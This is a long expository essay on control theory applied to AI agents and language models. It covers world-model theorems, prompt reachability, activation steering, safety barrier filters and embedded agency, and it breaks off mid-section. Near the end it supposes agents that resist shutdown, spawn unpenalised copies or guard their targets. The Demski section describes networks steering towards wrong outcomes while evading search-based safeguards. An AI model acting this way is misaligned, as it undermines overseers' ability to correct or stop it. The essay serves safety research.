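Even a poor agent reveals an accurate model if it can achieve long enough goals, but rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound on the model's error at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0047. This is almost five times the event's probability, so the agent's model might give the event a probability of zero.

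Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal, whereas here the observer must already know the goal and uses it, together with the agent's behaviour, to infer the environment. Richens and colleagues add that if an agent acts well according to mistaken beliefs about its environment, the same procedure recovers those beliefs.

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate result about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no limit on any single probability. If an optimal agent picks igniter A over igniter B to get a flame at the next step, A is at least as likely to work, but their chances might be 90% and 10%, or both might be 1%. They conclude that these agents need to know which action is better but don't need a world model. Neither result covers agents that can eventually reach any single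 state but can't follow a sequence, because their goals have depth 1 but aren't immediate.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. For the agents with the most experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200. For those with the least experience, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155 over the same range.

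Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked, apparently because an agent only needs to do well on average.

These agents, however, already had an explicit world model, which they built from their experience and used for planning. The observer's procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment was a fair and successful test of the procedure. After 10,000 random steps, an agent has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a 20% probability from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, which is roughly the error in the recovered model. So the procedure seems to have extracted nearly everything the agents had learned. But the experiment didn't test whether an agent without a built-in model acquires one, so only the theorem supports that claim.

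### Randomness and hidden states

Real agents often choose actions partly at random and see only part of their environment. Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent's choices are less informative when they are random. An agent that picks between the two buttons by tossing a coin always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choice reveals nothing about the igniter. The extension therefore requires δ to be below one half, and its error bound is looser. With fifty attempts and δ = 0.1, the bound for the igniter rises from 0.068 to 0.11.

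I would not rely on the extension to hidden states as evidence that agents with poor sensors must have rich models. Suppose the agent can't see whether the burner is lit. After pressing a button, it can act at random, because in an environment where every state is reachable, random actions will eventually include ten attempts from cold. It needs to know the igniter's odds to choose the button, but it may achieve the goal without finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out this oddity and attributes it to goals that refer to the true states. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know anything about the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

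Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work. An observer can offer the agent a choice between two goals: one successful lighting, or several failures in a row. Three failures in a row have a 34% chance and four have a 24% chance, so a perfect agent chooses three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. Those two choices alone place the igniter's success rate between 0.276 and 0.318.

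### Would a language model agent qualify?

A coding agent's environment doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions very well. The agent sees only part of the machine's state, colleagues change files while it works, and it can delete things that nobody can restore.

Competence is a bigger problem. The theorem gives arbitrarily accurate models for long goals if δ stays fixed, but δ usually grows with the length of the goal. Suppose an agent fails 1% of sub-goals, and failing any sub-goal means failing the whole goal. At depth 101, it succeeds 36% as often as a perfect agent, and the error bound for the igniter is 0.11. At depth 1,001, it succeeds 0.004% as often, and the bound is 3.1, which is uninformative because an error in a probability can't exceed 1. The bound for this agent is tightest at a depth of about 100. It may be too pessimistic here, because the procedure uses only the agent's first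 action, and an agent can choose well and then execute badly.

The test goals also take away the main advantage of feedback. An agent that joins an unfamiliar software project can't know that one of the tests fails at random 30% of the time. A sensible agent would run the test a few times before deciding what to do. But under the two-button goals, it must commit with its first action, and it is judged against an agent that already knows the odds. So a coding agent could become very capable by trying things and reading the results, yet not meet the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent must learn some things on the job when it can't learn the environment's dynamics in advance.

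Even when the assumption holds, the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A lookup table with the correct button for each k would pass the igniter test. A table covering every goal in a realistic environment would be impossibly large, so it is reasonable to guess that a trained network produces its answers from something more compact, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

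### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks draw on a world model when they learn something new. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The transformer predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

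Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force directly from the masses and distances, but the network's predictions were poor. When they used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

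In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues tested networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that represents the game as boards should treat those sequences alike on a new task. They gave boards random labels, trained each network on a few examples, and checked whether its other predictions matched for identical boards and differed for different ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 on identical boards and 0.62 on different boards. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. All the Othello-trained networks tended to group together boards that allowed the same next moves, which was all the information they had needed to predict a legal move.

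Earlier work on Othello seemed more favourable. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a network's internal representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed to match. Both findings can be true, because a network may use this representation to choose legal moves without relying on it when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues also warn that if a probe can read several versions of the state from a network, it can't show which one the network uses.

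The orbit experiment is compatible with the theorem about goals, because the transformer took no actions and had no goals. Its accurate predictions of the next position are close to what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes what the transformer lacked as the mechanism that determines why the planets move as they do. The theorem about changed environments requires something more like that mechanism. An agent that had to cope with a heavier sun, without any new data, would need to know how mass affects motion. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar environment.

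The failure may be due to the type of network. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lemos and others in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design did recover the law of gravity from orbits.

### Building the model in

Engineers give some agents an explicit model and a planner, as in model predictive control, so these agents clearly use a model. The agents in the 20-state experiment were of this kind. After only wandering at random, they could plan for goals they had never practised. But such an agent can plan only as well as its model predicts, and accurate models of real systems are hard to learn. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent could avoid this problem by using the world as its own model, sensing and reacting as it went.

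Richens and colleagues think their theorem removes much of the appeal of Brooks's approach, since a general agent has to learn a model anyway. I think this goes a little too far. The theorem implies that the agent's behaviour must encode the information in such a model, but training a policy directly might still be the easiest way to get it there.

The two approaches are also less distinct in language models. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that predicting the next piece of text can teach a model either to act or to predict consequences, depending on whether that text is an action or its result. In a record of a terminal session, for example, a command is followed by its output, so a model that learns to continue the record learns to predict both.

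In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained language models specifically to predict what an agent will see next, given the history and its latest action. The models cover seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web browsers and Android phones, and their training data came from more than ten million recorded interactions. The team can also tell the simulator what should go wrong. In one example, it is told to imitate a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space, so that a large software package downloads normally and then fails to unpack.

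The team trained agents with the simulator and reports larger gains than from training in real environments alone. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model to predict environments before training it to act, and the resulting agent did better on seven benchmarks. The paper cites the theorem of Richens and colleagues as a reason to build world models, but the theorem would also apply to a capable agent without this extra training. The benchmark gains are better evidence that the training helps. They don't show that the agent predicts the result of a command before choosing it, because knowing more about terminals could improve its commands without any such prediction.

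## How is control theory applied to language models and the agents built on them?

In the coding agent's loop, the language model is part of the controller and the code is the environment. Much of the research that applies control theory to language models instead treats the model as the environment and the controller as a person or program that chooses prompts or alters the model's internal activity. Other researchers analyse a whole agent loop, or put a language model above an ordinary controller and study whether the combination stays stable.

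### Which outputs can a prompt reach?

Before designing a controller, engineers want to know what the system can do. The *reachable set* from a starting state contains every output that some sequence of inputs can produce. A system is *controllable* if every output is reachable from every starting state. For example, no controller can make the weak heater described earlier hold the room at 20 degrees on a 5-degree night.

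*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies these definitions to language models. A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the whole text so far. At each step, either the controller adds a token or the model adds the one it rates most likely, so the state gets longer, unlike the room's state, which is always a single temperature. Bhargava and colleagues exclude the trivial solution in which the controller writes the desired output itself.

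The researchers took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for short prompts that, placed before a passage, would make the model continue it with a chosen token. When the target was the token that actually came next, they found a prompt of at most 10 tokens over 97% of the time on all three models, which had 7 to 40 billion parameters. This is an easy target because training teaches a model to predict such tokens. For targets among the model's 75 most likely continuations, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the model's full ranking of tokens by likelihood, the success rate fell to 46% on Falcon-7b. Even so, prompts of four tokens or fewer turned some of the least likely tokens into the most likely.

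These figures are lower bounds, because the search can miss a prompt that works. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a theorem that rules out some outputs, but only for a single *self-attention* layer, the part of the network in which tokens exchange information. The layer's output is the sum of a contribution from the prompt and one from the fixed text. If the fixed text's contribution has a component at right angles to the target output that is larger than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can cancel that component. The constant γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest size allowed for a prompt token's vector. It isn't known whether a similar limit holds for a network with many layers, and the search for prompts doesn't test the theorem.

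### Can users get what they ask for?

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies dialogues rather than single tokens. Its *dialogue process* starts from some opening text. At each turn the user adds a message, the model replies, and a program scores the reply for a property such as length, or formality on a scale from 0 to 1. A score is reachable from an opening if some sequence of user messages leads to it. The model is controllable over a range of scores if it can reach every score in the range from every opening.

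Nobody can try every dialogue, so Cheng and colleagues sample them. They divide the scores into N bins and draw user messages at random from a chosen distribution. Suppose they want to observe, with probability at least 1 − δ, every bin that such messages reach with probability p or more. It is enough to run at least N dialogues and at least

ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

With ten bins and both δ and p at 0.05, that means 104 dialogues from one opening. To estimate what is controllable, the tester repeats this for several openings and keeps only the bins that appeared every time. A second theorem gives the number of openings, which is 57 if a bin must be reachable from 90% of openings to count and the tester accepts error levels of 0.05. The uncertainty in the 57 estimates adds up, so 90% confidence in the final result requires about 181 dialogues per opening, or roughly 10,000 in total.

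The proofs assume that the scores are bounded and the samples are independent, but nothing about how the model works. The guarantee holds only for the openings, messages and scoring program that the tester chose. A bin that never appears in the samples may still be reachable by a message that the tester's distribution rarely or never produces.

In the main experiment, a user asks for a story with a given formality score. If the story's measured score differs from the request, the user replies that it was too formal or too informal and repeats both scores. Three models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, had five turns. When the first request contained no examples, none could cover the whole formality range, and all leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models' stories often overshot the target.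 This resembles a feedback loop whose gain is too high, but only by analogy, because Cheng and colleagues didn't estimate a gain.

Among Qwen models, coverage improved with size up to 14 billion parameters. When given no examples, the largest model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that current models are seldom controllable even on simple tasks, but their results are more mixed. Gemma3-4B followed requests for an odd or even number, or for text of a certain length, almost perfectly. Image generators did worse, and the best one was typically off by 3.5 when asked for up to 20 objects. The language models tested were small compared with the leading commercial ones, so the study is more useful as a guide to testing controllability than as evidence of how controllable the strongest models are.

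The 97% in the earlier study is compatible with these failures because the two studies tested different inputs and outputs. Bhargava and colleagues searched through arbitrary strings, including meaningless ones, for a prompt that would produce one particular token. Cheng and colleagues used ordinary requests and tested whether a property of the whole reply could take every value from nearly every opening. They checked by hand that some input can produce stories with a formality of 0 and 1. A model can therefore be controllable with arbitrary strings but not with ordinary requests, which are all that most users write.

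### Steering a model's activations

A controller can also act inside the model. As text passes through a transformer, each layer turns one long list of numbers, the *activations*, into another. In *activation steering*, researchers add a vector to these activations to change the model's behaviour without retraining it. For example, to reduce toxic language, they record the average activations for toxic and for harmless text, then shift the model's activations in the direction from the toxic average to the harmless one.

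Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, point out that common steering methods look like proportional control. The layers take the place of time steps, and the error at layer k is the difference r(k) between the two averages. Their own method adds the two other standard terms:

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The vector u(k) is the correction at layer k, and the three K's are gains. If one coordinate has an error of 4 at layer 0 and 3 at layer 1, and the gains are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the correction at layer 1 is 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.8. The last term is negative because the error is already shrinking, and it limits overshoot.

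They tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic continuations. They measured toxicity with a trained classifier and, separately, with a language model acting as judge. The table compares the method with the best proportional one and includes scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and steering | Toxic, by classifier | Toxic, by judge | MMLU score |
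|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, none | 4.17% | 13.42% | 53.1 |
| Gemma2-2B, proportional | 0.68% | 3.23% | 51.8 |
| Gemma2-2B, all three terms | 0.51% | 2.90% | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B, none | 5.80% | 15.00% | 65.3 |
| Llama3-8B, proportional | 1.21% | 5.09% | 64.2 |
| Llama3-8B, all three terms | 0.72% | 4.36% | 64.5 |

Steering clearly works here, though it slightly reduces general ability. The evidence that the extra terms help is weaker. On Gemma, they lower the classifier's figure by 0.17 percentage points, but the figures with and without them each have a reported spread of 0.21 across ten runs.

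Nguyen and colleagues also prove that proportional steering leaves a permanent error under a constant disturbance, as proportional control does in the heated room, and that the integral term removes the part of the disturbance that steering can affect. They assume that each layer, together with the proportional correction, shrinks the average error, and they treat all variation between prompts as disturbance. The toxicity results don't test those assumptions. "Permanent" is also imprecise here, because a network has only a few dozen layers and the process stops at the last one whether or not it has settled.

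It is also debatable whether this is feedback. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the vectors once, from averages over training prompts, and add the same vectors to every new prompt. Errors shape the vectors during that calculation, but the finished system doesn't measure the error on the text the model is processing. By the definitions used for the heated room, it is open-loop, like the heater fixed at u = 1.

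### Filters that stop a model at a boundary

Sometimes the aim is to keep a system out of a dangerous region rather than to bring it to a target. Engineers do this with a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive in the safe region and zero at its boundary. The rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Suppose a room must never exceed 25 degrees, so that h = 25 − T, and α is 0.5 per hour. At 20 degrees, the room may warm by at most 2.5 degrees an hour. At 24 the limit is 0.5, and at 25 it is zero. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, describe the usual way to enforce this. A filter sits after the main controller and makes the smallest change to each command that satisfies the rule, so a command that already satisfies it passes through untouched.

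For a language model, a classifier can serve as h. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses a learned safety classifier to define a safe region among the model's hidden states, and corrects the state during generation if it approaches the region's edge too quickly. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), an overview of the field, describes another filter that intervenes in the choice of each token. It also reports a theorem that, under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier qualifies as a barrier function for almost every setting of the model's weights when the controller's only input is one extra token at the start of the prompt.

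An ordinary barrier filter lets the system come arbitrarily close to the boundary, which leaves little room for errors in the model of its behaviour. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that keeps the system a set distance from the boundary, and proves that this distance holds throughout generation for suitable starting points. In simulations on a small transformer, the filter kept the system farther from the boundary. This illustrates the theorem but doesn't show that the filter works on a model in practical use.

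In all these designs, the guarantee applies to the classifier's score, so a toxic sentence that the classifier rates as harmless passes through without violating the guarantee.

### Rewriting the same text fifty times

The simplest loop built from a language model feeds each output back as the next input, with no tools or external environment. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, studied two such loops as dynamical systems. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations" and ran for 50 steps on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The prompt for one loop was to reword the text slightly more naturally while keeping exactly the same meaning, and the prompt for the other was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

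Tacheny tracked meaning by representing each sentence as a vector, and adjusted the similarity scores to match human judgments. *Local drift* compares each sentence with the previous one, and *global drift* compares it with the first. A score of 1 means maximum similarity.

| | Rewording | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first sentence | Settles near 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
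| Stable clusters of meaning | Yes | None |

Tacheny calls the first loop *contractive* and the second *exploratory*. The number of clusters depends on how tight a cluster has to be. The rewording loop has five clusters at the strictest of three settings, two at the middle setting, and one at the loosest. The two clusters at the middle setting cover steps 0 to 18 and 21 to 50, although 15 of those 49 sentences are outliers.

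These are real measurements, but Tacheny describes them in terms that overstate what they show. Tacheny defines an exploratory loop as one with unbounded or aperiodic movement, yet no movement here can be unbounded, because every sentence vector has length 1 and so lies on a sphere. Tacheny also concludes that the prompt rather than the model determines how a loop behaves, but testing two prompts on a single model can't show that the model makes no difference.

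Settling down also doesn't prove stability in the control engineer's sense, which concerns what happens after a disturbance. Testing that would require altering the sentence halfway through the run and checking whether the loop returned to the same meaning. The rewording loop also has no set point. Each step takes only the latest sentence as input, so nothing pulls the text back toward the original once its similarity to the original has fallen to 0.75.

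Tacheny states that the analysis treats the model as a black box, that 50 steps can't establish what happens in the long run, and that distances between vectors are assumed to reflect differences in meaning. That last assumption is harder to accept for an agent carrying out a task. Two versions of a program can differ by one character and behave completely differently, and text can stay close in meaning to a request while the agent abandons the goal, which is why researchers measure goal drift in other ways.

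### How much of the loop may an agent change?

An agent can also change the controller while the loop is running. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) define agency as the authority to do this, rather than as the pursuit of goals. They describe five levels of agency, each of which includes the ones before it. For example, a thermostat with a fixed rule is autonomous because it works without human help, but it has the lowest level of agency.

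| Level | What the AI may change during operation | In a heated room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Applies a fixed rule with a gain of 0.4 |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | Adjusts the gain as it learns how the room responds |
| 3 | Which strategy or tool it uses | Switches between simple feedback and a planner with a forecast |
| 4 | How the components connect | Inserts an estimator between thermometer and controller |
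| 5 | Its goals and the overall design | Lowers the set point to save fuel |

On this scale, a coding agent that chooses among tools is at level 3, and one that reorganises its own workflow is at level 4.

Eslami and Yu then prove a condition under which a system with all these powers is stable. They describe it as a budget. In the version they use for their simulation, the margin is

λ = γ − Lρ − βτ − (ln ν)/D

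γ is the rate at which the system settles when the controller stays fixed. Parameters that change at a rate of up to ρ reduce this by Lρ, and a total delay of τ reduces it by βτ. The last term is the reduction from switching, where D is the average time between switches and ν is the largest factor by which one switch can set the system back. At level 5, changes of goal reduce the rate further. If λ is positive, the system returns to equilibrium exponentially fast.

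The condition shows that the loop can diverge if the agent switches between controllers too often, even when each controller is stable on its own. In the simulated system, γ is 0.609 and ν is 2.2, so without delay or adaptation, an average of 1.30 seconds between switches is enough to keep the loop stable. If the agent also adapts its parameters at a rate of 0.15, the required average rises to 1.61 seconds because adaptation reduces the stability margin. An agent that always picks the strategy that looks best at the moment may switch too often to meet this requirement, even if no single choice is bad.

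The theorem is sound if its assumptions hold, but the simulations are a weak test of it. They use systems with two state variables and contain no language model. The system settled in a run with λ = +0.217 and diverged in one with λ = −4.66, but both values are far from the boundary. A more careful test mapped stability over many combinations of switching time and delay. The paper's text places the observed boundary with no delay near 1.2 seconds between switches, but a figure caption gives 1.35, which would conflict with a guarantee of stability from 1.30 upwards.

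The constants are the main obstacle to applying this analysis to language model agents. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that bounds such as L may be hard to verify when a language model makes the decisions, and they do not analyze ambiguous instructions. In their level 5 result, the state that returns to equilibrium includes the variables that describe the goal. The theorem therefore covers only agents whose goals settle down, and it takes the goals they settle on as given.

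### A slow supervisor above a fast loop

In the simulated system, a delay of 0.24 seconds uses up the whole margin even if the agent never adapts or switches, so a language model that takes several seconds to answer could not meet the condition. For this reason, Du and Chan, whose survey covers language models in networked machines such as power grids and robot teams, recommend running the fast loop with a conventional controller, whose stability engineers can prove. The language model supervises by occasionally adjusting the controller's settings, and each setting stays in force until the next one arrives.

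They then translate the language model's faults into problems that control engineers already know. A slow answer is a delay, and a failed call is a lost message. Because the model writes its settings in tokens, they take only certain values, like a rounded signal. A plausible but wrong answer becomes a bounded disturbance:

θ = θ* + δ

where θ is the setting the model chose, θ* is the ideal one and δ is the error. They assume that large errors are improbable, with some known limit on the probability of exceeding each size. If the fast controller's response never changes by more than L times the change in its settings, an error of δ disturbs the action by at most Lδ. A loop that tolerates small disturbances then stays near where it should be.

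In the heated room, suppose the language model chooses the set point for the proportional controller. If it chooses 22 instead of 20, the heating rises by 0.8 at first, and the room settles 1.6 degrees warmer. If it chooses 200, the same calculation gives a room temperature of 162 degrees. A check that accepts only set points from 15 to 25 keeps the room within 4 degrees of where it would settle with a set point of 20. In this case the bound comes entirely from the check, so it holds however unreliable the language model is.

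Du and Chan call their argument "a design template, not a theorem", because its assumptions have to be justified for each application. Two of them are especially doubtful. One is that limiting the probability of error is enough. If each call independently has a 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one in 100 calls is 63%. The other is that errors behave like an outside disturbance. A language model reads measurements before it answers, so its mistakes can depend on the state of the system. If it raised the set point by 1.5 degrees for every degree the room warmed, each departure from equilibrium would grow by 10% per step, even though each mistake would start out small. A fixed limit on the set point would contain the damage but wouldn't make the loop stable.

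In their survey, Du and Chan rank applications by how well control theory's guarantees hold. The guarantees are strongest when a language model only writes a controller that engineers verify before use, weaker when the model supervises a proven controller, and weakest when the model chooses the actions itself. Du and Chan place autonomous agents that plan and use tools in this last group. They identify the lack of formal stability proofs for loops containing language models as the field's central open problem.

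A coding agent normally has no proven inner loop to fall back on, which leaves only an external monitor. The survey describes one that turns a user's safety constraints into formal rules and blocks any action that would break them. Such a monitor could stop the agent from deleting a protected file, but it wouldn't make the agent's edits converge on working code.

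## What does the control description leave out about agency?

Coding agents lack a stability proof, perhaps only because nobody has found one yet, but some critics see deeper gaps in the control description. A thermostat doesn't compare alternatives or revise its set point, and people can predict the room's temperature without modeling the thermostat itself. A capable agent may differ in all three ways.

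### Comparing alternatives

To find a good gain for the heated room, a designer can try a hundred values in a simulator, score each one and keep the best. The controller in the room can't go back and try a different heater setting, because each setting changes the temperature it has to respond to next.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimisation, *selection* and *control*. A selection process can try any candidate directly and gets feedback on each, and only its final output matters. One example is an algorithm that tries many combinations of weights for a neural network. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. The missile follows a single path, every turn affects which turns are still possible, and it gets full feedback too late to use it.

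The difference between selection and control affects how we measure success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. An observer can measure selection by comparing the winner with a random candidate, but measuring a controller requires imagining paths that it didn't take. Suppose it is 10 degrees outdoors and a controller holds a room at 18. If the heater can add at most 1.2 degrees per step, fixing it at a random setting would leave the room somewhere between 10 and 22, with one chance in 12 of being within half a degree of 18. If the heater can add up to 4.8 degrees, the range is 10 to 58 and the chance is one in 48. The controller therefore looks four times as impressive with the stronger heater, even though it holds the room at the same temperature and doesn't use the extra heat.

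Demski wrote the essay in response to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about what happens when training, which is a selection process, produces a network that is itself an optimiser. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search.

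Demski accepts this for bottle caps but objects that the definition also excludes plants, which achieve complicated goals without any visible search. It may also exclude guided missiles, if they track the target with a simple model and calculate their course from a formula. A trained network that worked this way could steer powerfully towards the wrong outcome without explicitly planning to betray its developers. A safeguard that looked for the heavy computation of an internal search would miss it.

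One of the definition's authors replied in the discussion under the essay that a system that searches will still pick something that scores well on its objective when given a very different input, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The author had little confidence in this argument and agreed that the damage comes from behaviour, but said the group had found no good definition based on behaviour alone. The author also suspected that complicated tasks require search. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are possible counterexamples because they played complex video games well without built-in search, though they might have learned to search internally.

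A controller can contain search, as in model predictive control, which is the obvious reply to the claim that control leaves search out. Demski makes the same point with chess programs. A chess program is a controller because every move it makes in a real game counts, but it chooses each one by evaluating many possible moves.

A planner can still succeed in its model and miss its target in the actual room. Suppose the model has the room losing 10% of the indoor-outdoor temperature difference per step, when it really loses 12%. At every step, the planner finds the heater setting that would bring the modeled room to exactly 20, but the actual room stays at 19.8. Demski compares this to the difference between a map and the territory.

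Whether an agent can select among real outcomes depends on what it can undo. A coding agent can write ten versions of a fix, test each on a copy of the program and keep the best. But if the task is to email all the customers, it has only one try because it can't take the emails back.

The distinction between selection and control is useful but not sharp. Demski tries several definitions and finds exceptions to each. Under one definition, earlier choices in selection don't affect later options. A gambler at a row of slot machines always has the same options, but Demski still calls this control because every pull wins or loses money. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

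A commenter added that finding the best option doesn't always take repeated trials. In the heated room, one program could find the optimal controller's setting of 18 degrees by trying every temperature, and another could find it by setting a derivative to zero. A definition that requires search seems to cover only the first program, though both would heat the room identically.

### Where goals come from

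The heated room's control loop does not explain why the set point is 20 degrees. In perceptual control theory, higher loops set the set points of lower ones, but this leaves the set points of the highest loops unexplained.

Selection can give a controller a reference value that no higher control loop chose. Demski notes that search processes, such as evolution or training in a simulator, often produce effective controllers. Evolution has no reference value itself, but organisms that happen to control useful variables leave more descendants, so a plant can end up with something like a set point. The resulting goal can differ from what the selection process favoured. People inherited a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, and they still have it where sugar makes them ill.

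A hierarchy of control loops explains where goals come from better than it explains how agents revise them. A higher loop can change a thermostat's setting from 20 to 22, but it can only adjust variables that someone has already connected to it. An owner who finds mould on the wall may start controlling humidity, which the heating system doesn't measure. A new loop with humidity as the controlled variable would then describe the owner's behaviour correctly, but it wouldn't explain the reasoning that led from the mould to humidity.

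A user can change a language model agent's goal just as freely, by telling it to forget the bug and find out whether anyone still uses the feature. The new request replaces the old set point without any rewiring. The loop diagram doesn't help explain how the model turns that request into something to look for, which depends on what the network learned.

### An agent inside its own environment

A control diagram puts the controller in one box and the environment in another. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that traditional models of rational action make the same separation, and they think real agents don't fit it. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to influence. *Embedded Agency* calls agents like Alexei "dualistic" because they are made of different stuff from their environment and interact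 with it only in set ways. *Embedded Agents* (2018), an earlier version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists some of the differences: Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, and can reason about and improve herself.

Even the heated room is harder to control when the controller is part of the environment. Suppose the controller is a computer that compares plans, and its waste heat adds 0.1 degrees per step. A heater setting that would otherwise hold the room at 20 degrees now holds it at 21. The controller could include its own heat in its model, but the amount depends on how long it spends planning, which it can't know exactly until it has finished.

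A choice also becomes harder to define. The room's formula treats the heater setting as an outside input, so it gives the next temperature for every setting, including the ones the controller rejects. If the model covers the whole house, including the computer, it must predict the setting too. Only one setting will occur, and it isn't clear what the model should predict for the others.

The agent's size causes another problem. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational agent, considers every computable environment it might be in. Proofs about such agents usually assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is among the possibilities the agent considers. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* objects that AIXI defines rationality only by making the agent much bigger than the environment it learns about. An agent inside the world can't normally store an exact model of the world, since the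 model would have to include the agent and the model itself. A very repetitive world could be an exception because it could have a short exact description, but the real world doesn't seem to be that repetitive.

Control engineers have never needed an exact model, which is a good answer to the problem of size. In the heated room, one number stands for the temperature of all the air, and integral action compensates for any constant influence the model omits, including the computer's steady waste heat. An agent needs a better model when it must plan far ahead with few chances to correct itself.

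The feedback model is less helpful when an agent can change its own parts. A coding agent's instructions, the tests, and the software that runs the model may all be files on the machine where it works. A single command could then alter the set point, the sensor or the controller as easily as the code it is working on. An engineer can add arrows to the diagram only for the effects they have thought of. Flint's definition of an optimising system avoids this problem by treating the agent and its environment as a whole, which may help an observer describe Emmy but doesn't give Emmy a way to choose actions.

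### Goals that an agent can reach

Once a room reaches its target of 20 degrees, heating it further makes things worse, but an agent that maximises a quantity never has enough of it. This difference underlies an argument that AI systems would be safer with bounded goals, like those of living things. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) points out that an organism can't maximise something like body temperature without harming itself. Organisms instead keep such quantities within a healthy range, which biologists call *homeostasis*.

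Bounded goals also encourage balance. Suppose two rooms are each 4 degrees too cold, and an agent has enough heat to warm one room by 4 degrees or both by 2. If the agent minimises the sum of the squared errors, it will split the heat evenly, because that leaves a total of 8, while warming only one room leaves 16. With enough heat for 12 degrees of warming, it would use only 8 degrees' worth. An agent that maximised the sum of the two temperatures would rate every division of the heat equally, and it would use all of it.

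However, an agent that can reach its target may still have a reason to keep acting. Suppose an agent wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and has counted 100, with a 1% chance that the count is wrong. A recount might cut that chance to 0.1%, and another to 0.01%. The number of paperclips is bounded, but the agent is maximising the probability of having the right number, which it can always raise a little further. It might guard the bin for the same reason. A simple thermostat doesn't have this problem, because it responds to the reading and does nothing when the reading is right.

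A penalty for effort would make the agent stop recounting. If success is worth 1 and each recount carries a penalty of 0.001, the first recount is worth doing because it raises the chance of success by 0.009. The second would raise it by only 0.0009, so the agent stops after one. But an agent penalized only for its own effort could start a copy of itself without the penalty and let the copy guard the bin. Defenders of bounded goals reply that the agent should also count the copy's effects on everything else the agent is supposed to keep within bounds. That seems right, but safety then depends on how well the agent predicts those effects, and not just on the goal being bounded.

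A bounded goal may also have no end point. Keeping a room at 20°C, unlike making 100 paperclips, is never finished. The room will cool if someone switches the controller off, so an agent capable of planning would have some reason to prevent the shutdown, even though its target is modest.

### Language models asked to keep quantities steady

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models could pursue bounded goals over many steps. They ran each task ten times on each of two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model received the full history of its observations, actions and rewards, and replied with one or two numbers.

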